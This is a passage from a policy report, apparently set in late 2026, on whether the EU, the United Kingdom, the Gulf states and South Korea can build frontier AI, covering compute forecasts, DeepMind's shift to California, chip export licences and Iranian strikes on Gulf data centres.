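By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 proposals to build AI gigafactories at 60 sites in 16 member states. The law governing the Union's shared supercomputers did not allow for gigafactories until the member states changed it in January 2026. Even at the speed of the United Arab Emirates, the fastest builder in the comparison by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a site approved the day after that change would not have had its first chips running until late 2027. At Germany's usual pace of 42 months,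 a site approved in December 2026 would start up in mid-2030.

The Union has built a set of smaller public machines. It has chosen 19 "AI factories", which attach AI services to supercomputers. The largest machine, JUPITER at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, more than six times the number Mistral used for Large 4. But thousands of scientists share it, and no one has set it aside for a single long training run.

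### Five percent of the world's compute

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, estimates the continent's computing capacity. Its figures include Norway and the United Kingdom, so the European Union's share is smaller.

| | Start of 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe's share of world AI compute | about 5% | 8% | slightly above 5% |
| World AI compute | about 30 GW | | about 370 GW |

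The forecast uses separate estimates for the world and for Europe. For the world total, the forecasters lowered the growth rates in an earlier projection by the AI Futures Project. Annual growth has already dropped from 3.4-fold to about 2.2-fold, and they expect it to fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print advanced chips, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. For Europe, they listed every known or announced AI data centre of at least 10 megawatts. These add up to about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and almost 21 in 2031. France would have 37 percent of that, and Norway and Germany 9 percent each.

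The forecasters assume that companies will build most of what they have announced and that European policy will stay about as ambitious as it is now. The first assumption is generous, since announced data centres are often delayed or cancelled. However, the list probably omits some sites that will open in 2030 and 2031 because companies have yet to announce them, which may explain part of the drop after 2028. The forecast is a sensible central estimate, but the trend in its last three years is less certain than the chart suggests.

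The forecast also counts data centres by location, regardless of who owns them. Two gigawatts would power about a million Grace Blackwell chips, while Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800. Most of the European capacity serves other purposes or other companies.

Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious course, in which Europe aims for a 15 percent share of compute by 2031. That would take about 56 gigawatts, 35 more than the default. At $25 billion a gigawatt, the extra chips alone would cost nearly $900 billion, almost four times the InvestAI target. The forecasters expect American companies to provide part of this investment. Their spending would raise Europe's share of compute without giving Europe a frontier developer.

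### What holds Europe back, and what it has

Europe buys its AI chips from American companies, and spending more money can't change that within a few years. France has small chip designers such as VSORA and Neurxcore, but CSET notes that it still relies on foreign, mainly American, chips and partners with Nvidia and AMD. CSET calls this partial sovereignty, meaning that a state controls some layers of its AI industry and depends on others for the rest. The US government has not cut Europe off from chips, but its treatment of Anthropic's models in June shows how quickly it could.

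European industry pays two to three times as much for electricity as American industry, according to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the Union's competitiveness. But in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, doubling the price of electricity harms a data centre less than a year's delay does, and Germany's projects run a year and a half behind American ones. Governments would help more by shortening the queue for grid connections than by subsidising power.

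European households save a great deal, but this capital is scattered because pension funds and banks invest mostly at home, under national rules. Few funds can invest a billion euros in a single deal. Even Mistral's round had a Korean lead investor, and its backers included American firms such as Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Nvidia.

France's great advantage is nuclear power. Reactors produce about two-thirds of its electricity, and in 2024 it exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported. That averages about ten gigawatts over the year, enough to cover the nearly eight that Europe 2031 projects France will need for AI in 2031. The surplus shrinks on cold winter evenings, but no other member state starts from a better position.

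France also trains excellent researchers. Meta and Google both run AI laboratories in Paris, and Mistral's founders previously worked at those companies. The Union is a market of 450 million people, and large companies such as Airbus and ASML already buy from Mistral. European governments could do more to steer demand toward European suppliers. President Emmanuel Macron complained in November 2025 that the Union has "a non-European preference de facto" in what its public bodies buy, and he asked for sovereignty criteria in choosing gigafactory sites.

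### One state or twenty-seven

The Union's members mostly spend money as 27 separate states. The Union's budget is about 1 percent of their combined income, so it can top up national spending but not replace it. For gigafactories, the Union pays up to 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment, the host countries must at least match that, and private companies pay the rest. Mistral's funding round combined the same sources on a smaller scale. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Commission set up with private investors, co-led the round, while Luxembourg and Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, each invested their own money.

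Other countries do not always treat the EU as a single unit when they sell it chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips. Ten member states, including France and Germany, got nearly unlimited access, while the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, got caps. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before it took effect. Member states also issue their own export licences, so the Dutch government rather than the Commission decides where ASML may ship its machines.

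Regulation is the exception, because the Union's AI Act is one law for all 27 members and the Commission itself enforces the part on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", a threshold Large 4 has probably passed. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developers of such models, and to demand that they restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. These powers are close to what a restraint agreement would need for products, but they do not allow the Commission to stop a training run whose results a company never sells.

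The EU's AI Act exempts systems for military and national security purposes, and the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. The EU therefore could not regulate a frontier model that France trained for its armed forces, and a treaty signed by the EU alone would not cover that model.

Europe has faced this problem before, with nuclear material. In 1973 the European Community's non-nuclear states and its nuclear authority, Euratom, entered a joint inspection agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. France, which had nuclear weapons, stayed out and later made a separate, looser agreement. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. An AI restraint agreement could divide the work similarly, with the Commission supervising companies such as Mistral, but it would also need France's signature and could not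 wait 24 years for it.

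## The United Kingdom and Google DeepMind

The United Kingdom left the European Union in 2020, so an EU agreement would not cover it, but it has a stronger claim to a place at the AI frontier than any remaining member. Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, began in London, and many of its researchers still work there. But Google owns the laboratory, so Britain hosts a frontier developer that it does not control.

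### From London to Mountain View

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The British government did not object and had few legal grounds to do so. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would make them more independent of Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without producing one.

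DeepMind kept training its own language models, such as Gopher in 2021 and Chinchilla in 2022, while Google Brain, a separate Google laboratory, worked in California. Google merged the two in 2023 under Hassabis. The researchers stayed on separate continents, which complicated decisions and frustrated people on both, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. After an embarrassing failure in image generation in 2024, Hassabis demanded more control and got it, according to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*. For a while, much of the power over Google's most important AI project was in London.

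That ended in August 2026. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, took over "all aspects of model development", according to a post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, quoted in *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). Kavukcuoglu reports directly to Pichai, and DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive. T-VINE's *Turkish AI pioneer Koray Kavukcuoglu takes the helm at Google DeepMind* cites Reuters as reporting that Google confirmed he has the final say on major decisions.

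Google does not publish how it divides the work on Gemini between its sites. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three anonymous DeepMind engineers said power was moving to California. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. But moves that outsiders can check support the engineers' account. Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important effort on AI coding, also left Britain for California, and most of the people who lead Gemini now work there. Staff in London still do a good deal of the research, but people in California decide which model to train and how much compute it gets.

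The training chips also appear to be abroad. Google trains Gemini on chips it designs itself, called TPUs, in several data centres at once. It does not name the sites, but its largest TPU clusters are in the American Midwest. Its British data centre, which opened in 2025 at Waltham Cross, north of London, mainly serves customers.

### How Gemini changes the count

The number of frontier states can depend on how a dataset labels Gemini. In a table that runs to December 2025, Epoch AI attributes every Gemini model jointly to the United Kingdom and the United States, while Gopher and Chinchilla count as British alone. The best score for each country depends on whether Gemini keeps its joint label (Epoch AI has since revised some scores slightly):

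| Country | Best score, Gemini as joint | Best score, Gemini as American |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 154 | 154 |
| United Kingdom | 154 | 117 |
| China | 145 | 145 |
| France | 135 | 135 |
| United Arab Emirates | 111 | 111 |

With the joint label, Britain ties with the United States and China comes third. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, ranked thirteenth, so defining a frontier state as the home of any top-twelve model would have included Britain and left out China. Without Gemini, the best British model in the table is Stable Beluga 2, which the London company Stability AI made in 2023 by adapting Meta's Llama 2. It scored slightly below GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had released more than a year earlier.

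The joint label fairly reflects where the research took place, but it would mislead anyone drafting a restraint agreement, because Britain could neither build the next Gemini by itself nor stop Google from building it.

### What the British state could do

The government's main power over foreign ownership comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or unwind deals that threaten national security, including deals in AI. Ministers can review only deals completed since November 2020, so they cannot use the Act to unwind Google's purchase of DeepMind. The Act does apply to assets such as software, algorithms and trade secrets, even when they pass between companies in the same group. If Google tried to transfer DeepMind's British code and patents to an American subsidiary, ministers could probably intervene. So far, though, Google has mostly moved people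 and authority, and the Act does not cover relocations or new reporting lines.

Ministers have been willing to use the Act. In 2022 they ordered Nexperia, a Dutch chip company with a Chinese owner, to sell at least 86 percent of a factory in Newport, Wales. Parliament can also pass a new law if existing powers are too weak, as it did on a single Saturday in April 2025 to give the government control over the Chinese-owned steelworks at Scunthorpe. Both cases, however, involved industrial plants that could not easily be moved abroad.

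DeepMind's most valuable asset in Britain is its researchers, and the government cannot compel them to stay. DeepMind has reportedly held some of its London staff to non-compete clauses of up to a year, which only keep people away from rivals. John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who all worked on the protein-folding system AlphaFold, recently left London posts at DeepMind for Anthropic. Google has paid large retention and equity bonuses to prevent such departures, and a British state company would struggle to match them.

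Gemini's weights are stored on Google's servers. A British court could order DeepMind's British subsidiary to hand over a copy, but Google could cut the London office off from its systems before the order took effect. If Washington gave Google an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, with no exemption for employees, many of DeepMind's London researchers would also lose access to the models they help build.

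Parliament could ban frontier work in Britain, and London's researchers would have to stop or move. Google would lose good people and some time, but it could continue training in the United States. The American government can halt the whole project because it has authority over the parent company, the decision-makers and most of the chips.

### A separated DeepMind

If the government overcame these obstacles and opened a British DeepMind with most of the London staff, the UK would start with a large team that has recently worked on frontier models, which no other middle power has. Some of the staff might welcome the change. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter against Google's April 2026 deal to supply Gemini to the Pentagon for classified work. A group of London staff then started a campaign for union recognition. One engineer told Nolan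 that many colleagues were upset about "losing some of the separation from Alphabet".

The new company would have no TPUs and none of Google's data or revenue, and its researchers would lose the internal software they use to run training. Matching Anthropic's compute bill would cost Britain about £30 billion a year, roughly half its defence budget, before it paid Google any compensation. That compensation would also be very large, since Mistral, a much weaker developer, is worth more than €21 billion.

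A cheaper version is easier to imagine. One-fiftieth of Anthropic's compute bill is about £600 million a year, and at that share of the leader's compute the lag formula gives a delay of about twelve months. The team would start close to the frontier and probably fall about that far behind, as long as its budget grew as fast as Anthropic's. A forced separation would most likely give Britain a company comparable to Mistral and cause a serious dispute with the United States.

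### Public machines and private ones

Britain's largest public AI machine is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly equal to an H100. Dawn, an older machine in Cambridge, has about a thousand Intel chips. If Isambard-AI trained a single model for two months at 40 percent of its peak speed, it would do about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, or half of what Mistral probably used for Large 4, but many research groups share the machine. The government plans to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030, but frontier training compute is growing at a pace that multiplies it by twenty in less than two years.

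Private data centres will be larger. Microsoft announced in September 2025 that it would install more than 23,000 Nvidia chips at Loughton in Essex, at a site that the British company Nscale is building. To attract more such projects, the government has created AI growth zones, which come from the AI Opportunities Action Plan it accepted in 2025. Data centres in these zones get faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. The first zone is at Culham in Oxfordshire, and others are in north-east England, Wales and Scotland. Most of the private capacity will probably serve American companies, as at Loughton.

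Electricity is a bigger problem for Britain than for most of its competitors. British industry paid about four times as much for it as American industry in 2024. In the data-centre model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a fourfold price would take about $1.3 billion off the value of an American site, more than twice the cost of a year's delay. Large data centres usually negotiate better terms than the industrial average, so the real loss is probably smaller. The government has promised growth zones a discount of up to £24 per megawatt-hour, which would close only about an eighth of the gap with the United States. British projects also take ten months longer than American ones to get their first chips running.

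### Money and new companies

The government has set aside up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI unit, enough to pay Anthropic's compute bill for about six days. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge describes the unit as working like a venture capital firm that helps start-ups grow, which is a sensible use of that amount. One of its investments is in Isomorphic Labs, a London company that uses AI to design drugs. But Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) describes Isomorphic as a unit of Alphabet, so some of the money for British AI sovereignty has gone to a company that an American group controls.

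Former DeepMind researchers have raised larger sums privately. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Silver has argued that AI must learn mainly from its own experience rather than from human text. If he is right, Ineffable could get ahead without matching the leaders' spending on language models, much as LeCun hopes to do in Paris. Otherwise its funding is probably too small, since $1.1 billion would pay for only about ten days of Anthropic's compute.

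Other founders have gone to America. Two former DeepMind researchers started Reflection AI, which is based in New York and raised $2 billion in October 2025. Oriol Vinyals, another leading DeepMind researcher, founded Discovery Loop with the Google veteran Jeff Dean, and Alphabet is an investor and supplier of compute. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) argued that Britain could outcompete other middle powers for talent, but that access to capital was still a barrier. Ineffable's funding suggests that a famous researcher can now raise the capital in London, at least for a first round. To stay at the frontier, a company would need to raise ten or twenty times as much the following year.

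### The AI Security Institute

Britain's most distinctive public asset in AI is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a testing body the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. Sandle reported for Reuters in April 2026 that AISI had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models. Its staff look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons, and for ways around a model's safeguards.

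This work gives ministers information that few other governments have. AISI and its American counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability one week after the model's release. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that in eighteen months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated company attack to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. If states ever agreed to limit frontier models, they would need people who can measure what a model can do, and AISI has already recruited and trained some of them.

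Testing a model requires access to it, good questions and modest computing power, but building one requires tens of thousands of chips for months, a huge and carefully filtered training dataset, and engineers who can keep training going when machines fail. AISI has little of what it would need to build one. Its budget of about £66 million a year is less than Anthropic spends on compute in a day. Some of its researchers came from frontier companies and could help to start a laboratory, but there are too few of them to staff one. The companies also give AISI access to their models voluntarily, and could withdraw it by choice or because Washington made them.

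### Organising the middle powers

Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help them do so. The London think tank's earlier *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) lists four strategies for such states. A state can specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. Britain has mostly aligned with the United States, and leading a group of middle powers would mean sharing more sovereignty.

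Britain could plausibly organise a group of countries that want to depend less on American companies. It hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where both the United States and China signed the declaration. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, told reporters in April 2026 that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI, but also that working with Britain's peers should not weaken its relationship with the United States. The British government will find it hard to lead such a group while it depends on American companies for its main AI laboratory and most of its AI computing.

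Cooperation would not make up for the members' lack of scale either, unless they pooled far more money than any of them has offered so far. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, identifies lack of scale as the weakness Britain and Canada share and suggests that they work together on deploying AI. This is a more realistic aim than a joint frontier model.

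In December, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argued that Britain could use its presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, to lead on global guardrails against losing control of AI, but that it would need the support of the United States and China. Britain can more easily offer its partners AISI's help in testing the models they buy, since few partners have people who can do that work.

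## The Gulf states

Unlike Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have few people who have trained a frontier model, but they do have money, cheap energy and empty land. Both governments are trying to use these resources to gain a place in AI, and the Emirates have gone further. CNAS finds that the Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI investment that governments have disclosed, although its totals mix announced plans with money already spent.

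### The Emirati bargain

In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, and the two governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. Its main project is a five-gigawatt AI campus, the largest such project outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Abu Dhabi company G42 leads the consortium building it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42, so the UAE government hardly needs legal powers to direct the company.

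In return for Nvidia chips, the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres for Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 had begun cutting ties with China a year earlier, in 2024, when Microsoft bought a minority stake in the company for $1.5 billion and took a seat on its board, on condition that G42 end its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology companies.

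These conditions restrict hardware and corporate partners more than models. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, a 2026 paper on the region's AI strategies, notes that G42 helped Abu Dhabi's AI university launch a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and that no contract seems to have prevented this. The Emirates also spread their investments. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, holds stakes in both Mistral and Stargate, and the government has committed between $35 billion and $59 billion to data centres in France. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, nevertheless told an audience in May 2026, "We are not hedging", as Essaid (2026) reported in *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*.

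### The Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE's five-gigawatt campus would power about 2.5 million chips of the kind in OpenAI's Abilene site, and the chips alone would cost at least $125 billion. The campus would use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's present demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The four nuclear reactors at Barakah, west of Abu Dhabi, generate about that much.

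Only the first phase, Stargate UAE, has a budget and a builder. It is a one-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion, and its first 200 megawatts would hold about 100,000 chips, as many as Abilene had in December 2025. G42 promised those 200 megawatts for 2026, but in late October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as expected. So did IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release from mid-November.

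Smaller clusters are already running in the UAE. The Abu Dhabi government's cloud, which Oracle runs, has more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, slightly more than Mistral used to train Large 4. Microsoft also runs Nvidia chips in the country and is spending $15.2 billion there. In May 2026 the first chips arrived for Aleria, an AI company in a group that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs. The National called this the country's first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips, presumably meaning the first for an Emirati owner.

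American companies will use most of the campus. Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary deal for 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has described a plan for running models that others have trained, saying that Stargate UAE could connect every Emirati government agency and business to the world's most advanced models.

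### HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, created HUMAIN in May 2025 to build data centres, sell cloud services and develop Arabic models. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) gives HUMAIN's target as 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, puts the full plan at more than six gigawatts and reports that HUMAIN says it is on schedule.

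The money raised so far is much less than the plan requires. Chips for 1.9 gigawatts would cost about $48 billion, and the Public Investment Fund has allocated about $40 billion to AI across all countries. In September 2026 HUMAIN was looking for an initial $2.5 billion from outside investors. It also has financing of up to $1.2 billion for as much as 250 megawatts, according to the Arab Gulf States Institute, a Washington think tank. Chips for 250 megawatts would cost about $6 billion, so the financing can pay for little more than land, buildings and power.

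CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* lists HUMAIN's partnership with Nvidia for up to 600,000 chips among the region's main deals. In November 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and HUMAIN to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about 6 percent of the total HUMAIN hopes for. It is unclear how many have reached Saudi Arabia.

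Saudi Arabia has made fewer promises about China. Huawei still supplies part of the 5G network of STC, the national telecoms company, despite US objections since 2019. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* asks whether the United States is unwilling to press Riyadh as hard as it pressed Abu Dhabi, or whether the Saudi relationship is too large to risk.

### What a chip licence allows

The US Commerce Department grants export licences to exporters, such as Nvidia or a server maker. Each licence names the goods, the quantity, the buyer and the final user, and normally lasts four years. Since October 2023, exporters have needed one to send the most advanced AI chips to either Gulf state. The buyer can use the chips for the purpose stated in the application. It needs new permission to resell them, lend them to an unapproved company or ship them to a third country, because American export law applies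 to a chip wherever it goes. The Commerce Department can change, suspend or revoke any licence without notice.

Renting is harder to police, because Chinese companies may generally rent chips abroad unless a licence forbids it. The approvals for G42 and HUMAIN require both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the department did not publish the details with its statement. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommended making them public. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether HUMAIN may rent its chips to a Chinese developer, or whether there is any limit on the size of the models G42 may train.

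Most of this procedure no longer applies to the Emirates. On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department let the Emirati government and approved companies receive advanced chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The approved companies include G42, its cloud subsidiary Core42, and American companies operating in the country. The department gave the Emirates' help against Iran as one reason. The ceiling of 35,000 chips therefore no longer seems to apply to G42, though the company is still not allowed to pass chips on to China. The rules may change again, since the Commerce Department finalised another AI export rule in mid-November, according to Combs (2026, *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*).

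### If the supply stops

Chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working if the United States cut off the supply of new ones, because Nvidia chips do not need Nvidia's permission to run programs and their driver software is installed on the owner's machines. The damage from a cutoff would depend on what else the United States withdrew.

| Washington withdraws | Effect at once | Effect over a year or two |
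|---|---|---|
| New chips | None on installed machines | The campus falls behind by about five months a year |
| Spare parts | Little, if the owner keeps a stock | The cluster shrinks by up to a tenth a year |
| Software updates and support | Little | Security flaws stay open and new methods run poorly |
| American operators | The site may stop | Local engineers have to rebuild the systems that run it |

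The five months come from the lag formula. If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, a campus that adds no compute will have a fifth of what it needs after one year. If algorithms also improve tenfold a year for everyone, the extra lag is ln(5) / ln(50), or 0.41 years. A campus without access to the leaders' methods would fall further behind.

The figure for spare parts comes from Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3. Over 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, and faulty chips or their memory caused about 220 of them. At that rate, roughly 9 percent of chips would develop a fault each year. A restart clears some of the faults, so the share of chips lost for good would be smaller.

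Losing the American operators would do the most harm. In October 2022, when the United States tightened its export rules on China, American equipment makers pulled their staff out of Yangtze Memory's chip factory in Wuhan within days. The factory kept producing because its own engineers knew the machines. At Stargate UAE, American companies will run the systems that assign work to the chips and could lock the site from abroad. G42 and Aleria would be in a better position at the clusters they run themselves.

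The June cut-off of Anthropic's models makes an order against chips in Abu Dhabi easier to imagine. But the June order switched off a service that ran on American servers, whereas an order against the chips would apply only to the people and companies that keep them running.

### Stakes in American laboratories

Gulf funds own shares in the leading American AI companies. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic. HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI early in 2026. Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, invested $12.9 billion in AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, more than any other Gulf fund. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that funds in the region were discussing taking part in a new OpenAI round of $20 billion to $30 billion. $30 billion would cover Anthropic's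 compute bill for about nine months.

These stakes bring profit, and probably goodwill, but little technology. A shareholder sees accounts and forecasts but does not receive model weights or training code, and American law discourages it from asking for them. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government panel, can review even a minority investment in a sensitive technology company if the foreign investor gets a board seat, a say in technical decisions or access to unpublished technical information. Funds that want a quick deal therefore accept a passive stake. No Gulf fund is known to hold a seat on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic, whereas Microsoft got a seat on G42's board with a smaller investment.

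Investors can still gain influence without a vote. In a 2025 memo that Wired obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he wanted Gulf capital because Anthropic's rivals had it, but worried that the hope of more money in later rounds would make investors harder to refuse. He thought Gulf data centres were more dangerous than Gulf shareholders, because a data centre puts chips under a foreign government. Since its November flotation, Anthropic can raise money on the stock market, which weakens any one fund's influence over it.

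### Local models and the people to build them

Abu Dhabi has trained its own models for years, including the Falcon series, which later fell behind. Its strongest recent work comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), whose Qwen-based model K2 Think came out in September 2025 with 32 billion parameters. MBZUAI reported that K2 Think answered about 71 percent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 73 percent twelve months earlier, so K2 Think was about a year behind on the kind of problem its makers had tuned it for, and probably further behind overall.

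In January 2026 MBZUAI followed K2 Think with K2 Think V2, built on a 70-billion-parameter model that the university trained from scratch. This was progress because V2 does not use Alibaba's weights. It is still much smaller than Mistral Large 4. If V2 also trailed the frontier by a year when it came out, it is now almost two years behind. Epoch AI's score of 111 for the best Emirati model is probably for a model older than K2 Think.

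G42 has worked with MBZUAI and the American chip company Cerebras on Jais, a series of Arabic models. They trained the first Jais on a supercomputer in California that G42 had paid for. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, now talks about exporting AI services from the Emirates, which requires cheap computing and reliable customers more than a frontier model.

The Gulf's supply of chips has grown faster than its research teams. The 35,000 chips that G42 may have bought under its first approval are nine times as many as Mistral used. Running at 40 percent of their peak speed, they would reach 10^26 operations in about five weeks, which would make an Emirati company a frontier developer by Schwab and colleagues' test. The company would probably still not have a frontier model, because few people in the country know how to use that much compute well.

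Salaries are a small part of the problem of hiring researchers. Paying 300 people, about the size of Moonshot's staff before Kimi K3, $1 million each would cost $300 million a year, less than a quarter of the price of those chips. But experienced researchers can earn that much in San Francisco, where they would have more compute and colleagues who have done the work before. MBZUAI has opened laboratories in Silicon Valley and Paris, which helps it hire but leaves part of its team abroad. The consultancy Strategy& says regional tensions also limit the Gulf's access to talent, and the war with Iran has made that worse.

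### The Iran war

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Wired-Gov's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* (2026). Iran was responding to American and Israeli air strikes that had begun in February. It said it had targeted cloud facilities because they supported military operations, and the American military did use Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments during its strikes. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) blames the United States for giving commercial data centres a military use.

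In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed it on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. The Arab Gulf States Institute notes that companies design data centres to keep out intruders, but that cheap drones can get past these defences.

*The Gulf sovereignty paradox* is fairly optimistic about the danger. Emirati air defences intercepted thousands of missiles and drones. When strikes on the Abqaiq oil plant in 2019 stopped nearly half of Saudi oil production, the operator restored full output within weeks because it had spare capacity and could replace parts quickly. Data centres are harder to restore. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, six months after the attack, and the owner of a destroyed AI cluster would have to wait for new chips,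 which are in short supply.

Six people told Reuters that the United Arab Emirates was revising its plans for the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country instead of a single one. Officials are considering air defences, underground halls and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. The Emirati AI company G42 says that work is progressing as planned. Spreading the chips out does little harm to a service that answers users' questions, but it complicates a frontier training run, in which all the chips must constantly exchange results. However, Google already trains Gemini across several data centres.

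The war has not driven investors away. Soliman argues that the strikes failed in their purpose, and he counts eight to ten gigawatts of planned capacity across the Gulf. By November, though, Responsible Statecraft's *Iran has a powerful card up its sleeve* (2026) warned of catastrophic economic damage if Iran attacked this infrastructure in earnest. A longer war would also affect chipmakers elsewhere, because Qatar supplies more than a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need, and much of the gas that generates Taiwan's electricity.

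### An annex or an independent holder

One view is that the Gulf is an extension of American computing. American companies will own or operate most of the machines, American courts can demand data that those companies hold there, and Washington decides each year whether to allow more chip exports. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a proposal for "digital embassies", which would go further by letting foreign governments and companies keep their systems in the Gulf under their own national laws. The Emirates have also invested so much in the United States that a break would be very expensive for them.

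*Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, argues that Gulf states do not intend to cut technology ties with China permanently and want to become a neutral hub where rival powers can all train models. Saudi Arabia's use of Huawei and Abu Dhabi's use of Qwen fit that account. A government that controls land, power and a large cluster could change partners if American terms became too harsh.

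For now the annex reading is closer to the truth, mainly because the Gulf lacks the people to use the chips without help. It fits the clusters owned by G42, Aleria and HUMAIN less well than the much larger American ones. A cluster cut off from new chips falls behind only while the frontier keeps moving. If the United States and China stopped training stronger models, a threat to withhold next year's chips would lose much of its force, and G42 could keep training with the chips it already had. An American promise of restraint would cover OpenAI's and Oracle's work in Abu Dhabi, but not G42's, unless the Emirates had also signed or had accepted limits on training as a condition of buying the chips.

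## South Korea

South Korea has more people who can use AI chips well than chips for them to use, the reverse of the Gulf states' problem. LG, SK Telecom and Naver all trained language models before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and in July 2026 a Korean start-up with fewer than 30 people released one of the world's better open-weight models, trained on 768 chips. Two other Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics, make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, which gives Seoul bargaining power. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, call the country the clear leader in sovereign AI.

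### The national tournament

The science ministry launched its Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025 to develop a model that Korean organisations could train, change and run without a foreign developer. The target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026).

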